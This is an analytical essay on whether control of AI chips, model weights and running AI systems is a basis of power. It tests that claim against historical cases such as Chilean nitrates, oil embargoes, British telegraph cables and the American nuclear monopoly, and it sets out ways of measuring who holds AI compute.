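# Control of AI Compute, Model Weights and AI Systems as a Basis of Power

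## What it means for AI to be a basis of power, and how to test the claim

Control of artificial intelligence (AI) as a basis of power is the idea that whoever controls the most capable AI systems, and the chips they run on, gains power over other states, companies and people, much as owners of land, capital and oil did in earlier periods. In the 2020s, people usually express the idea through a comparison with oil. When the US State Department introduced Pax Silica, its initiative on AI supply chains, it compared the role of computing power in this century to that of oil and steel in the last, a comparison that the think tank CSIS quotes in *If Compute is the New Oil*. The governments that signed the *Pax Silica Declaration* make a milder claim, calling AI a "transformative force" for their prosperity and expecting value to flow through every level of the supply chain, from minerals and energy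 to finished models. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) go further and argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power, and that democracies have only a short time in which to pull ahead.

### How a frontier AI system comes about and runs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to such a model, plus the skilled staff who combine them. Data are the text, images and other examples from which the model learns. Algorithms are the procedures that determine the model's design and how it learns. Compute is the processing power that a stock of specialised chips supplies over time. Data centres house the chips and provide them with electricity, cooling and fast connections.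 Data centres of all kinds already use about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025).

The model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. During training, the network makes a prediction about an example, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science for governments. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers. Assembling the resources to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces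 a file of weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

Running a trained model is called inference, and every run uses chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models calculate for longer when they are used, and less from making models bigger. A developer therefore needs compute long after training ends. It also needs more than the model, because people use an AI system, which combines one or more models with an interface, filters and often tools such as a web browser. Most users reach the system over the internet and never receive the weights. Open-weight models are the exception, since their developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

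### Power as a resource and power over outcomes

Saying that a state or a company has power can mean two things. In the older usage, power is a stock of resources, which an analyst measures by adding up population, territory, wealth, armies and navies. In the later usage, power is a relation in which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The political scientist David Baldwin contrasts the two in a handbook chapter, *Power and International Relations*, and sides with the relational view. On that view, "the United States has power" is incomplete without a scope (which part of B's behaviour changes) and a domain (who B is).

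The case of the USS Pueblo shows why the distinction matters. North Korea captured this American intelligence ship in 1968, and the United States did not get it back despite being far stronger. The American planes loaded with nuclear weapons served to deter a nuclear attack and were no help in rescuing a ship at short notice. Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), used the case to explain "the paradox of unrealized power", the regular failure of strong states to get their way. He preferred to explain such failures by the analyst's having counted resources suited to a different task, like a fine bridge hand in a game of poker, rather than by the holder's lack of skill or will to use what it had.

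A count of chips is weak evidence of power until the analyst specifies whom the owner wants to influence and what the owner wants them to do. A lead in AI might help a software company win its rival's customers but do nothing to help a state move a neighbour's army off disputed land.

The relational definition of power fits AI poorly in one case. A ruler who replaces officials with AI systems no longer has to influence the officials, and a definition that counts only influence over others would miss this gain in power. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power more broadly, as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. Their definition covers an actor who gets a result without changing anyone's behaviour.

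### The strong claim and its rivals

Erich Grunewald makes an explicit version of the strong claim in *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Grunewald argues that compute, like oil and steelmaking capacity, is scarce, controllable, concentrated and useful.

The evidence that compute is useful comes from what companies spend on it and what they get in return. OpenAI reportedly spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, and for over a decade models trained with more compute have scored better on tests of ability. The essay puts the United States' share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, using estimates from 2025 at the latest. The supply chain is even more concentrated. Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer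 TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Each of these is a chokepoint, a step controlled by so few parties that they can cut others off, with no quick substitute. As evidence that governments can control compute, IAPS cites the American export controls on China, which require a licence to send specified goods, software or access abroad, though it concedes that they work imperfectly.

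The essay cites the price of Nvidia's flagship chip, which tripled in real terms over five years, as evidence of scarcity. This is weak evidence, because the newer chip also does far more calculation. The rental price of a single chip model is a better guide. The hourly price of an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose 60 per cent in a year, according to a figure from the consultancy SemiAnalysis in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Ageing hardware normally gets cheaper, so a rise of that size points to a real shortage.

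Sceptics of the strong claim fall into two camps. The first holds that compute is one input among several. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says AI competition rests on data, algorithms and computing power, and that China does well in the first two. Sastry and colleagues think compute is unusually important, but write that compute alone does not determine capability. They note that the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind most current models, used about as much data and compute as had been available before. Van de Graaf expects energy, chips and minerals together to decide who dominates.

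IAPS argues that compute is the bottleneck and the largest expense, but this is only partly convincing. If every serious competitor can buy an input and only some have the staff to use it well, that input can take most of the budget without determining who wins. The inputs also affect each other. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer, then cut the compute of one of his teams, and he left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the cut and his departure were linked.

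The other camp argues that AI spreads too fast for anyone to keep control of it. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, John Villasenor argued in a piece for the Brookings Institution that chip shortages had pushed Chinese companies to train models more efficiently, and that these methods would help them even more once China made its own advanced chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a more general way for AI to spread, called distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and so gains part of its ability without needing its weights. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples.

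IAPS replies to Villasenor that nobody treats a shortage of compute as an advantage, since countries negotiate to import chips and companies use each gain in efficiency to build larger models and serve more users. This refutes the idea that having less compute is better, but not the argument from diffusion. If followers can cheaply reach the level the leader had last year, the leader stays ahead, but no particular ability is exclusive to it for long. Distillation cannot carry a follower past the leader because it needs a stronger model to copy. The remaining disagreement is whether power comes from having an ability at all or from having it before others do.

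Grunewald's argument also appeared in Peter Wildeford's newsletter, where readers raised a different objection, that compute is manufactured, unlike oil, so a country without compute can in principle build some. One reader also asked where the productivity gains were, and objected that the essay infers strategic importance from concentration without showing it through results.

### Five tests

These disputes mix several questions, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another. Five tests keep them apart.

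| Test | Question to ask | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Does demand exceed what suppliers can deliver in the relevant time? | Buyers wait, or pay more for the same item, and new supply is slow to arrive |
| Excludability | How far can the holder keep others from obtaining or using the resource? | A determined rival goes without, or gets much less, at a cost the holder can bear |
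| Convertibility | How readily can the holder turn it into other forms of power? | It changes results in several fields, such as trade, war and politics |
| Durability | How long does the advantage last once rivals respond? | It lasts longer than the holder needs to make use of it |
| Command | Can the holder make the resource act, change what it does, or stop it? | Orders take effect even if others would prefer to refuse |

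Oil in a wartime blockade passes the test of scarcity, unlike seawater, but a scarce resource can become abundant. In the late 1990s, companies laid enormous amounts of optical fibre. Engineers then learned to send many more signals down each strand, which left much of the network unused. One of Wildeford's readers suggested that the same could happen to data centres.

An oil field also passes the test of excludability, since its owner can fence it and close the pipeline, but a published theorem fails it. Economists also distinguish rival goods, such as a barrel of oil, which one party's use makes unavailable to others, from non-rival goods, such as the theorem, which many can use at once. In Sastry and colleagues' analysis, chips resemble the oil field, while data, algorithms and trained models are closer to the theorem.

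Money is the standard example of a convertible resource. Political scientists call this property fungibility and dispute its extent. Nuclear weapons convert poorly, because a resource that is decisive in one setting can be a handicap in another. Baldwin remarked that threatening voters with nuclear attack would guarantee defeat in a New Haven mayoral election.

Bases of power differ in how long they last. Farmland yields for generations, while advance knowledge of a company's results is very valuable until the company announces them. That knowledge can still make its holder rich, because a short lead is enough if the holder can turn it into something lasting before it runs out.

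Owning a resource does not guarantee command of it, as armies show, but people tend to assume it does, so command is the test they most often skip. Stead and Hobbs observe that heads of state have always had to rely on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them, and company leaders have had to rely on boards and executives. If the owner lacks command, someone else holds the power the resource gives, whereas if the resource stops being scarce, that power fades for everyone.

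### Compute, weights and running systems

"Control of AI" can mean control of the chips, the weights or the running systems, and different parties often control each. Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* describes a supply chain in which chipmakers sell to equipment manufacturers, which sell servers to data-centre operators, which rent capacity to customers, often for several years. An operator such as CoreWeave has compute without owning the models its customers run on it. It has the power to switch the machines off, but that does not entitle it to retrain a customer's model or direct its work.

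A developer that trains on rented machines is in the reverse position, because it has the weights but depends on the machines' owner to run them. A person who downloads a large open-weight model but lacks the hardware to run it is in the same position. Publishing weights also splits control in a different way, because the developer keeps its own copy but can no longer change or stop anyone else's.

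A business that builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model directs a running system without having the chips or the weights. The developer sets limits on this use and can withdraw permission for it. An intruder who hijacks a system may direct it without any permission. Stead and Hobbs list hacking, hidden loyalties and seizure by a government among the ways control of AI could change hands suddenly.

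The same separation complicates any claim about what a country holds. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and records which ones each country's companies occupy and which take place on its soil. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland occupy nine positions, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies occupy one, while Vietnam's territory hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips. Liu and Turobov stress that having a headquarters or factory in a country is not enough to establish that its government controls the activity. A government that wants to use a data centre on its soil may find that a foreign company owns the chips, a second company owns the weights, and the staff who know how to run the system work elsewhere.

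## What earlier strategic resources gave those who controlled them

People who compare AI with oil or nuclear weapons assume that those resources gave their holders power. To check this against history, an analyst needs to know what share of the resource each holder had, what the holder obtained, how others responded and how long the advantage lasted, but popular comparisons tend to cover only the share.

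### When a resource counts as strategic

Governments have applied the word "strategic" to everything from machine tools to soybeans, usually without defining it. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-makers, so companies and individual armed services, left to themselves, invest too little or take too much risk. Nationalization here means the degree to which the externality favours or harms one country relative to its rivals, not state ownership.

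The factors multiply, so an asset that scores near zero on any of them is not strategic. Infantry platoons need the M240 machine gun, but most countries can easily make or buy one, so its externality is close to zero. Basic medical research has large externalities, but its benefits spread to rivals too.

Ding and Dafoe describe three forms of the externality, which they call logics. Under the cumulative logic, early producers build up advantages that keep newcomers out. China's aircraft-engine makers, for example, still lagged behind the leaders despite state support. Under the infrastructure logic, an asset improves so much of the economy or the armed forces that no single investor can collect the full return, as with American railways between 1850 and 1890. Under the dependency logic, a country relies on a chokepoint that an adversary could close. China's recent controls on rare-earth exports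 exploit such dependence.

All three logics apply to oil. A few large companies dominated the industry, oil broadly improved economies and armed forces, and countries burn so much of it that they struggle to stockpile enough. The logics can conflict. When Churchill considered switching British warships from coal to oil, he had to weigh greater speed and range against giving up a fuel that Britain mined at home.

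All three also apply to chips. Few companies can afford the research and gain the experience needed to keep up. Better chips improve computers, machine tools and robots. A small group of suppliers serves both weapons makers and civilian industry.

Ding and Dafoe find all three logics in AI but consider the infrastructure logic the most important. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and expect that if it follows the same pattern, it will take decades and many complementary inventions to spread effectively. They think the dependency logic has received disproportionate attention. Their example is chipmaking machinery, a market in which American companies held about half of worldwide sales. Refusing to sell the machinery to China exploits China's dependence, but European and Japanese competitors may gain the lost sales and grow stronger.

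The cost of training frontier models has risen since Ding and Dafoe reached this view, which makes the cumulative logic more important than it looked in 2021. Their formula helps a government decide where to intervene, and does not measure the power an asset brings. They note that even nuclear weapons may score low, because governments already take full account of their effects.

### Chilean nitrates and the German substitute

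Farmers and explosives makers need nitrogen in a chemical form they can use. In the late nineteenth century, most of it came from sodium nitrate, or saltpetre, in the Atacama Desert. Chile seized the Peruvian and Bolivian parts of the desert in the War of the Pacific (1879–1883), and by the 1890s Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the nitrogen used worldwide, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*.

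Control of nitrates gave Chile money. Its export tax on them came to provide at least half of government revenue, and by the mid-1890s the central government had given up the direct taxes it introduced around the time of the war. Historians disagree about who got the rest of the money from nitrates. Monteón (2003) describes the charge that British investors drained the nitrate wealth from the country and financed the overthrow of President Balmaceda when he tried to stop them.

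Chile produced the nitrates, but Britain used them against Germany in the First World War by cutting off the supply. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had warned in 1903 that a power able to close Chile's few harbours could leave its opponent almost incapable of fighting. In 1913 Chilean nitrate supplied 116,000 of the 222,500 tons of nitrogen that Germany consumed, according to a German newspaper account reproduced in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015). On 8 December 1914 the Royal Navy sank the main ships of a German squadron near the Falkland Islands, and Germany received no more direct shipments for the rest of the war.

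Germany was almost completely cut off from imported nitrate, yet it fought on for nearly four years. In September 1913 the chemical company BASF had begun making ammonia from nitrogen in the air, using a process that Fritz Haber had devised and Carl Bosch had scaled up. The process met less than 2 per cent of German demand that year. In January 1915 the government agreed to subsidise an expansion with six million marks, and by May BASF was turning ammonia into the concentrated nitric acid that explosives factories needed. In the meantime, an older method, which makes calcium cyanamide from carbide and nitrogen, supplied much of the munitions industry. BASF's output grew from 20 tons of ammonia a day when its first plant opened to 650 tons a day from two plants by the end of the war.

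1914-1918-online repeats a judgement that without synthetic nitrogen, Germany would have run out of munitions and lost by 1915. If that is right, the blockade came a few years too late, because the substitute had recently moved from the laboratory into production. The blockade also gave Germany a reason to build plants that made little commercial sense in peacetime. Travis thinks synthetic ammonia and the acid made from it might have remained one industrial novelty among many without the war.

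Chile kept its nitrate customers well after it lost its monopoly. It produced 2.8 million tonnes in 1913 and 3.2 million in 1929, but by then synthetic producers had pushed down the world price. The Guggenheims, an American mining family, introduced new refining methods that slowed the industry's collapse but didn't stop it, according to *Nitrate Industry*. Chile's dominance had lasted about thirty-five years.

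### Oil as a weapon in 1941 and 1973

Ding and Dafoe report that the United States supplied about 80 per cent of Japan's oil before the Second World War. When Japanese troops entered southern Indochina in July 1941, the US government froze Japan's assets and in effect stopped oil sales, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile followed. American officials wanted Japan to withdraw from its conquests. Japan had enough oil in stock for two years at most, and its leaders decided to act before it ran out. In December they attacked Pearl Harbor and the European colonies in South-East Asia, and early in 1942 they captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

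The American oil embargo of 1941 failed to change Japanese policy, and Japan went to war within five months. Lack of oil eventually crippled Japan's armed forces, but only because American submarines sank the tankers carrying fuel home from the oil fields Japan had captured. An embargo can therefore weaken a rival without making it comply, and a rival that expects to grow weaker has a reason to fight early.

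In October 1973, while Egypt and Syria were at war with Israel, Arab oil producers cut production and banned shipments to the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries. They pumped roughly a third of the world's oil, and their cuts removed about 7 per cent of world supply. Their central demand was that Israel leave the territory it had occupied in 1967.

The ban did not isolate its targets, because oil companies supplied them from elsewhere and sent Arab oil to other countries. This spread the shortage across all importers. In a 1988 comparison of five of the affected countries, the political scientist Roy Licklider found little change in their policies towards the conflict beyond public statements. Most of the producers lifted the ban on the United States in March 1974 without securing their central demand.

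The oil producers did become much richer. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in a few months, and Saudi Arabia's oil revenue rose about fivefold between 1973 and 1974. High prices gave importers a reason to save fuel and made drilling in the North Sea and Alaska profitable. Importing governments built emergency stocks and founded the International Energy Agency to share supplies in a crisis. In 1986 the price collapsed. The export ban had lasted five months and the producers' power over prices had lasted little more than a decade, although they kept control of their oil.

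### British telegraph cables

In the early 1890s British companies owned about two-thirds of the world's submarine telegraph cables. They also made most of the cable and had privileged access to gutta-percha, the tree latex used to insulate it. Much of this latex came through British-ruled Singapore. The network gave Britain a military advantage, and it also earned money in peacetime because commercial users in other countries paid to send messages over it.

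Other governments saw the danger and paid for their own cables. Germany opened a line to New York by way of the Azores in 1900. The line was enough for peacetime business, but in August 1914, on the second day of Britain's war with Germany, a British ship cut the German cables in the Channel. Germany could not do the same to Britain. A British defence committee had calculated in 1911 that an enemy would need to cut 49 cables to isolate the country.

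Germany then had to rely on radio and on neutral countries' lines, which British codebreakers could monitor. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States in a telegram that passed through London on an American diplomatic line. Britain decoded it and gave it to Washington. Its publication helped bring the United States into the war, though Germany's submarine campaign probably mattered more.

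Britain gained more from its telegraph cables by carrying other people's messages than by refusing them. Its lead in cables lasted about half a century. Rivals had already reduced that lead by laying their own cables, but radio reduced it more, because from the late 1920s short-wave stations could send messages across oceans far more cheaply. In 1929 the British cable and radio companies merged under government pressure to protect the cables from competition.

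### The American nuclear monopoly

Between July 1945 and August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It also tried to control the supply of uranium. In 1944 it and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up uranium, beginning with the rich ore of the Belgian Congo, and by the end of 1945 the trust's managers believed they controlled nearly all known production. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need up to twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he thought it lacked good ore.

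The Soviet Union took four years to build an atomic bomb. Soviet forces captured uranium in Germany in 1945, and Soviet-run mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia soon supplied more. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had also passed the design of the American plutonium bomb to Moscow, and the first Soviet device was a close copy. As Ding and Dafoe note, uranium ore is plentiful and fairly widespread. The attempt to corner the supply failed because the buyers had assumed that the known deposits were the only ones.

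It is hard to establish what the United States gained from its four-year atomic monopoly. The monopoly did not stop a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the Soviet blockade of West Berlin that June. It may have made Stalin more cautious, but when an attack doesn't happen, there is little evidence of why. The American stockpile was also small, with about 13 bombs in mid-1947.

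Political scientists still dispute whether nuclear superiority lets a state coerce others. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) that it mostly does not. They examined more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or hand something over, and found that nuclear-armed states did not get their way more often than other states. In their view, using a nuclear weapon would do the attacker more harm than most demands are worth, so the target does not believe the threat. A threat to retaliate against an invasion is easier to believe, which makes the weapons better for defence than for extracting concessions.

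Matthew Kroenig defends the opposite view in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). He argues that in a crisis between nuclear powers, each side raises the risk of war until one backs down, and that the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept more risk. He studied 20 crises involving nuclear-armed opponents and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to achieve its aims. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the Soviet Union removed its missiles when the United States had far more warheads. Critics reply that the United States also had overwhelming conventional forces around Cuba, and that it secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey.

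The two sides disagree partly because they count different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann count demands for change, including those against states without nuclear weapons, while Kroenig also counts a state as successful when it defends what it already has. Sechser and Fuhrmann's evidence is more relevant to the years of American monopoly, because Kroenig studies crises between nuclear powers and there was only one such power before 1949. Their evidence suggests that even complete control of a decisive weapon gave the United States little ability to dictate terms, though four years is a small sample.

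### Older resources beside compute and weights

The older bases of power differ from one another as much as they differ from AI. The entries below for compute and weights are provisional because both have mattered to states for only a few years.

| Test | Land | Capital | Oil | Armies | Compute (provisional) | Weights (provisional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Supply is nearly fixed | Varies with saving and credit | New fields take years to open | Limited by people and money | Short now, but factories can make more | Copies cost almost nothing; the best models are few |
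| Excludability | High for whoever occupies it | High where courts protect property | High at the well, low once cargo is at sea | High while soldiers obey | High in the owner's building, lower after sale | High while secret, none once published |
| Convertibility | Food, rent and taxes, but slowly | Very high in a market economy | High, as fuel or as revenue | High in war, low in trade | Broad, but needs models and staff | As broad as the model's abilities, but needs chips |
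| Durability | Generations | Years to generations | Decades for a field | Only while someone pays and equips them | A few years before newer chips overtake it | The file lasts; the lead may not |

Command is not in the table because it depends more on the holder's relations with soldiers, officials and contractors than on the resource. In 1914, Britain decided who received the nitrates that Chile owned.

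### Where the analogies mislead

An embargo on chips would affect a country that owns its chips more slowly than an oil embargo would, because chips last for years while oil is used up. In 1941, Japan could estimate how many months its oil would last. A country that can no longer buy chips can keep running the ones it has, though it falls behind as rivals install newer ones. A provider can cut off rented compute immediately, so an analyst estimating the effect of a cut-off needs to know whether the country owns its chips or rents them.

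A monopoly on chips is also easier to break than one on oil deposits, because chips are manufactured. But chips wear out and newer designs overtake them, so their owners have to keep buying. A chip factory is therefore more like an oilfield than a data centre is, because the factory's owner can keep selling replacements, while a data centre loses value every year.

Model weights, unlike oil, can be copied without the owner losing them. In this respect they are closer to the Haber process or the bomb design that Klaus Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union. Even with that design, the Soviet Union still needed uranium, reactors and years of industrial work. Someone who steals weights needs only chips to use them, so theft could transfer much more of the advantage at once.

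The nuclear analogy also fails because states get most of the value of nuclear weapons without using them, whereas companies and governments use AI every day. Kroenig and his critics disagree mainly about whether anyone believes a threat to use nuclear weapons. AI can change who is richer or better armed without anyone issuing a threat, so the poor record of nuclear coercion is weak evidence that AI will bring little power.

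All these comparisons also suffer from selection bias. Nitrates, oil and the bomb are famous because control of them led to wars, crises or fortunes. People don't usually draw analogies to resources that officials called strategic but that turned out not to matter. Ding and Dafoe find examples of these in American policy of the 1980s. In 1986 the US government declared the whole machine-tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports, even though producers in several countries made the standard models. The limits held back new European suppliers who were reducing American dependence on Japan.

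### Sovereign oil and sovereign AI

Chip and cloud companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models, which they present as a way for a country to control its own AI. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares these offers with the dealings of British and American oil companies in the Middle East before the producing states nationalised the industry. It focuses on the contracts between foreign companies and their host governments, whereas most comparisons with oil, including the slogan "data is the new oil", concentrate on the resource. Its evidence on AI comes from Nvidia's blog posts about sovereignty from 2019 to December 2025 and from material by cloud companies and model developers.

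The Arabian American Oil Company, or Aramco, presented itself as Saudi Arabia's partner in building a modern state while it depended on the king's support for access to oil. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company calculated the government's royalties with technical formulas that limited what Iranians could bargain over. New contracts in the 1970s gave producing states more formal control, but a government that could not inspect a company's operations had little authority over it in practice. Many states also continued to rely on foreign engineers after nationalisation, because local staff had mostly learned to operate equipment rather than design it.

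Yew and colleagues see a similar dependence in AI. A "sovereign cloud" may keep European data in Europe while an American company can still cut off service, and American law may require it to hand over the data. Nvidia's NeMo tools for building models are open source, but using them in a finished product requires a licence priced by the number of Nvidia chips. The paper suggests judging such deals by how much skill they transfer, as Aramco, now Saudi-owned, scores its suppliers on local training, research and wages.

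Company publicity shows what companies promise, but it is weak evidence of what governments have lost, and the paper does not measure how much control any buyer of sovereign AI has in practice. The paper also acknowledges that the two industries differ greatly, because oil companies came to buy a resource that the host country already had, while AI companies come to sell one. That difference probably weakens the host's position with AI companies. An oil state that nationalised its wells still had the oil in the ground and could hire engineers or find new buyers. A government that seizes a data centre gets machines that will be out of date in a few years, and it still needs a foreign supplier to replace them.

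## Measuring who holds AI compute and capability

Published estimates of the American lead over China in AI computing power range from five times to fifty times. Much of that spread arises because people count different things. An analyst using such a figure has to know its unit, the chips it covers and the rule for assigning each chip to a country.

### Units and their errors

Analysts measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that a neural network performs. For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total, where a token is a word or part of one:

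training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the developer keeps those numbers secret, an outsider can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the fraction of top speed achieved. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 40 per cent of top speed perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Outsiders usually guess that fraction, and guessing 30 per cent when it is really 50 makes the estimate two-fifths too low. Neither method includes failed experiments or the compute used to serve users afterwards.

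Stocks of AI chips are commonly measured in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world total passed 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch works mainly from chip sellers' revenue, which sellers record when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, so the total includes some chips that are weeks or months away from being used.

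Top speed is also a poor guide to how well a chip runs a finished model, which depends heavily on memory and on connections between chips. Epoch has built a second index that estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once on long tasks. World capacity grew 4.6-fold on that index in the year to mid-2026, but only 2.6-fold when measured by 8-bit speed. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, says that one of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips counts as eight H200s on this index. But in a check with a real model, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted output. H100-equivalents probably understate the advantage of whoever has the newest chips, but it is uncertain by how much.

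Analysts can measure a data centre's size in megawatts, which they can estimate from satellite images even if its owner publishes nothing, because electrical and cooling equipment is hard to hide. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of AI computing equipment. Its computing capacity is only about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Huawei's chips do less calculation per unit of electricity than Nvidia's, so comparing megawatts overstates China's relative computing capacity. A whole site also draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so comparing one country's chip power with another's site power can give a result that is wrong by a factor of two.

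None of these units measures what a model can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, and treats each result as depending on the model and the test together:

expected score = S(a × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, and S is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Analysts fit C, D and a to all the results at once, which lets them compare models that have no tests in common. The scale has no natural zero, so a model scoring 150 is not twice as capable as one scoring 75.

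Epoch AI scores Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The best score has lately risen by about 15 points a year, so the interval covers nearly half a year of progress, which is not much less than the average American lead measured with the index. Comparing two models therefore proves little, and an average over several years is more reliable. The national labels are also doubtful. The same table lists Google DeepMind, Google's London-based laboratory, under the United Kingdom, but elsewhere Epoch AI credits the United States with every frontier model since 2023.

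### Location, owner, supplier and user

In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia and planned to train a model and fly home with it, according to a podcast episode by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also publishes on AI risk. The chips in those servers count as Malaysian by location, American by supplier and Chinese by user. If the company that rented them out is from a fourth country, they count as that country's when classified by owner.

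The location of AI compute shows which government can send inspectors or cut off the electricity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

Measuring compute by ownership shows who decides which customers can use it. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This is close to the share located in the United States, but the two figures cover different sets of chips because these companies also own data centres abroad.

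The American share is even higher when measured by supplier. Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, a Croatian report on research at Oxford, says over 95 per cent of the world's AI chips come from American suppliers. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of computing power even in China by the end of 2027.

Use of compute matters most for judging whose models will improve, but it is the hardest measure to count because cloud companies rarely say who rents what. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk's newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their compute from rented machines abroad. If Epoch's 10 per cent covers the other four-fifths, China's share by use is about 12.5 per cent, and counting by use reduces the American lead from about 7 to 1 to below 6 to 1.

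### Countries that host other people's data centres

The best-known map of AI compute by location divides countries into a "Compute North", a "Compute South" and a "Compute Desert". Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins drew it in 2024 from a census of public cloud services. The North has enough computing infrastructure to develop AI, the South can mainly run finished models, and the Desert has no meaningful AI compute, according to the summary in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026). In the later Oxford count that Mreža reports, 33 countries had data centres able to train or run AI, which leaves most of the world's countries in the Desert. Of those 33, 24 had chips suited to training advanced models.

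The census counted cloud "regions", groups of data centres that a company offers to customers, because cloud companies keep chip numbers secret. TIME reported that China had more regions with AI chips than the United States, while the most advanced chips were concentrated in the United States. A region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with tens of thousands, so the census shows which countries have some capacity but gives little indication of how much.

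It also doesn't show who runs the machines. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) investigated this for 775 data-centre projects outside the United States in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* They searched public sources on 193 countries until the third quarter of 2024 and found projects in 123. For each project they recorded the nationality of the operator, meaning the company that runs the site or provides the cloud service. Few projects disclose their chips, so they used investment as a stand-in for compute. The projects, some only planned, were worth $360 billion in total.

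| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, excluding China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Richardson and colleagues then estimate how much of the world's compute the American government could claim legal authority over. An outside estimate puts 54 per cent of capacity inside the United States, and American companies operate 48 per cent of the rest by value, which gives

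0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The result is rough, partly because the 54 per cent covers very large data centres of all kinds, including many that do no AI work. The sum also counts every project with an unknown operator as beyond American reach. If American companies run about 75 per cent of those projects, as they do of projects with a known operator, the total rises to nearly 90 per cent. Including the missing data on China would lower the total. The paper's figure of about 53 per cent for the share of investment operated by foreign companies is too high because it includes Chinese companies' sites in China. Without them, the share is about 49 per cent.

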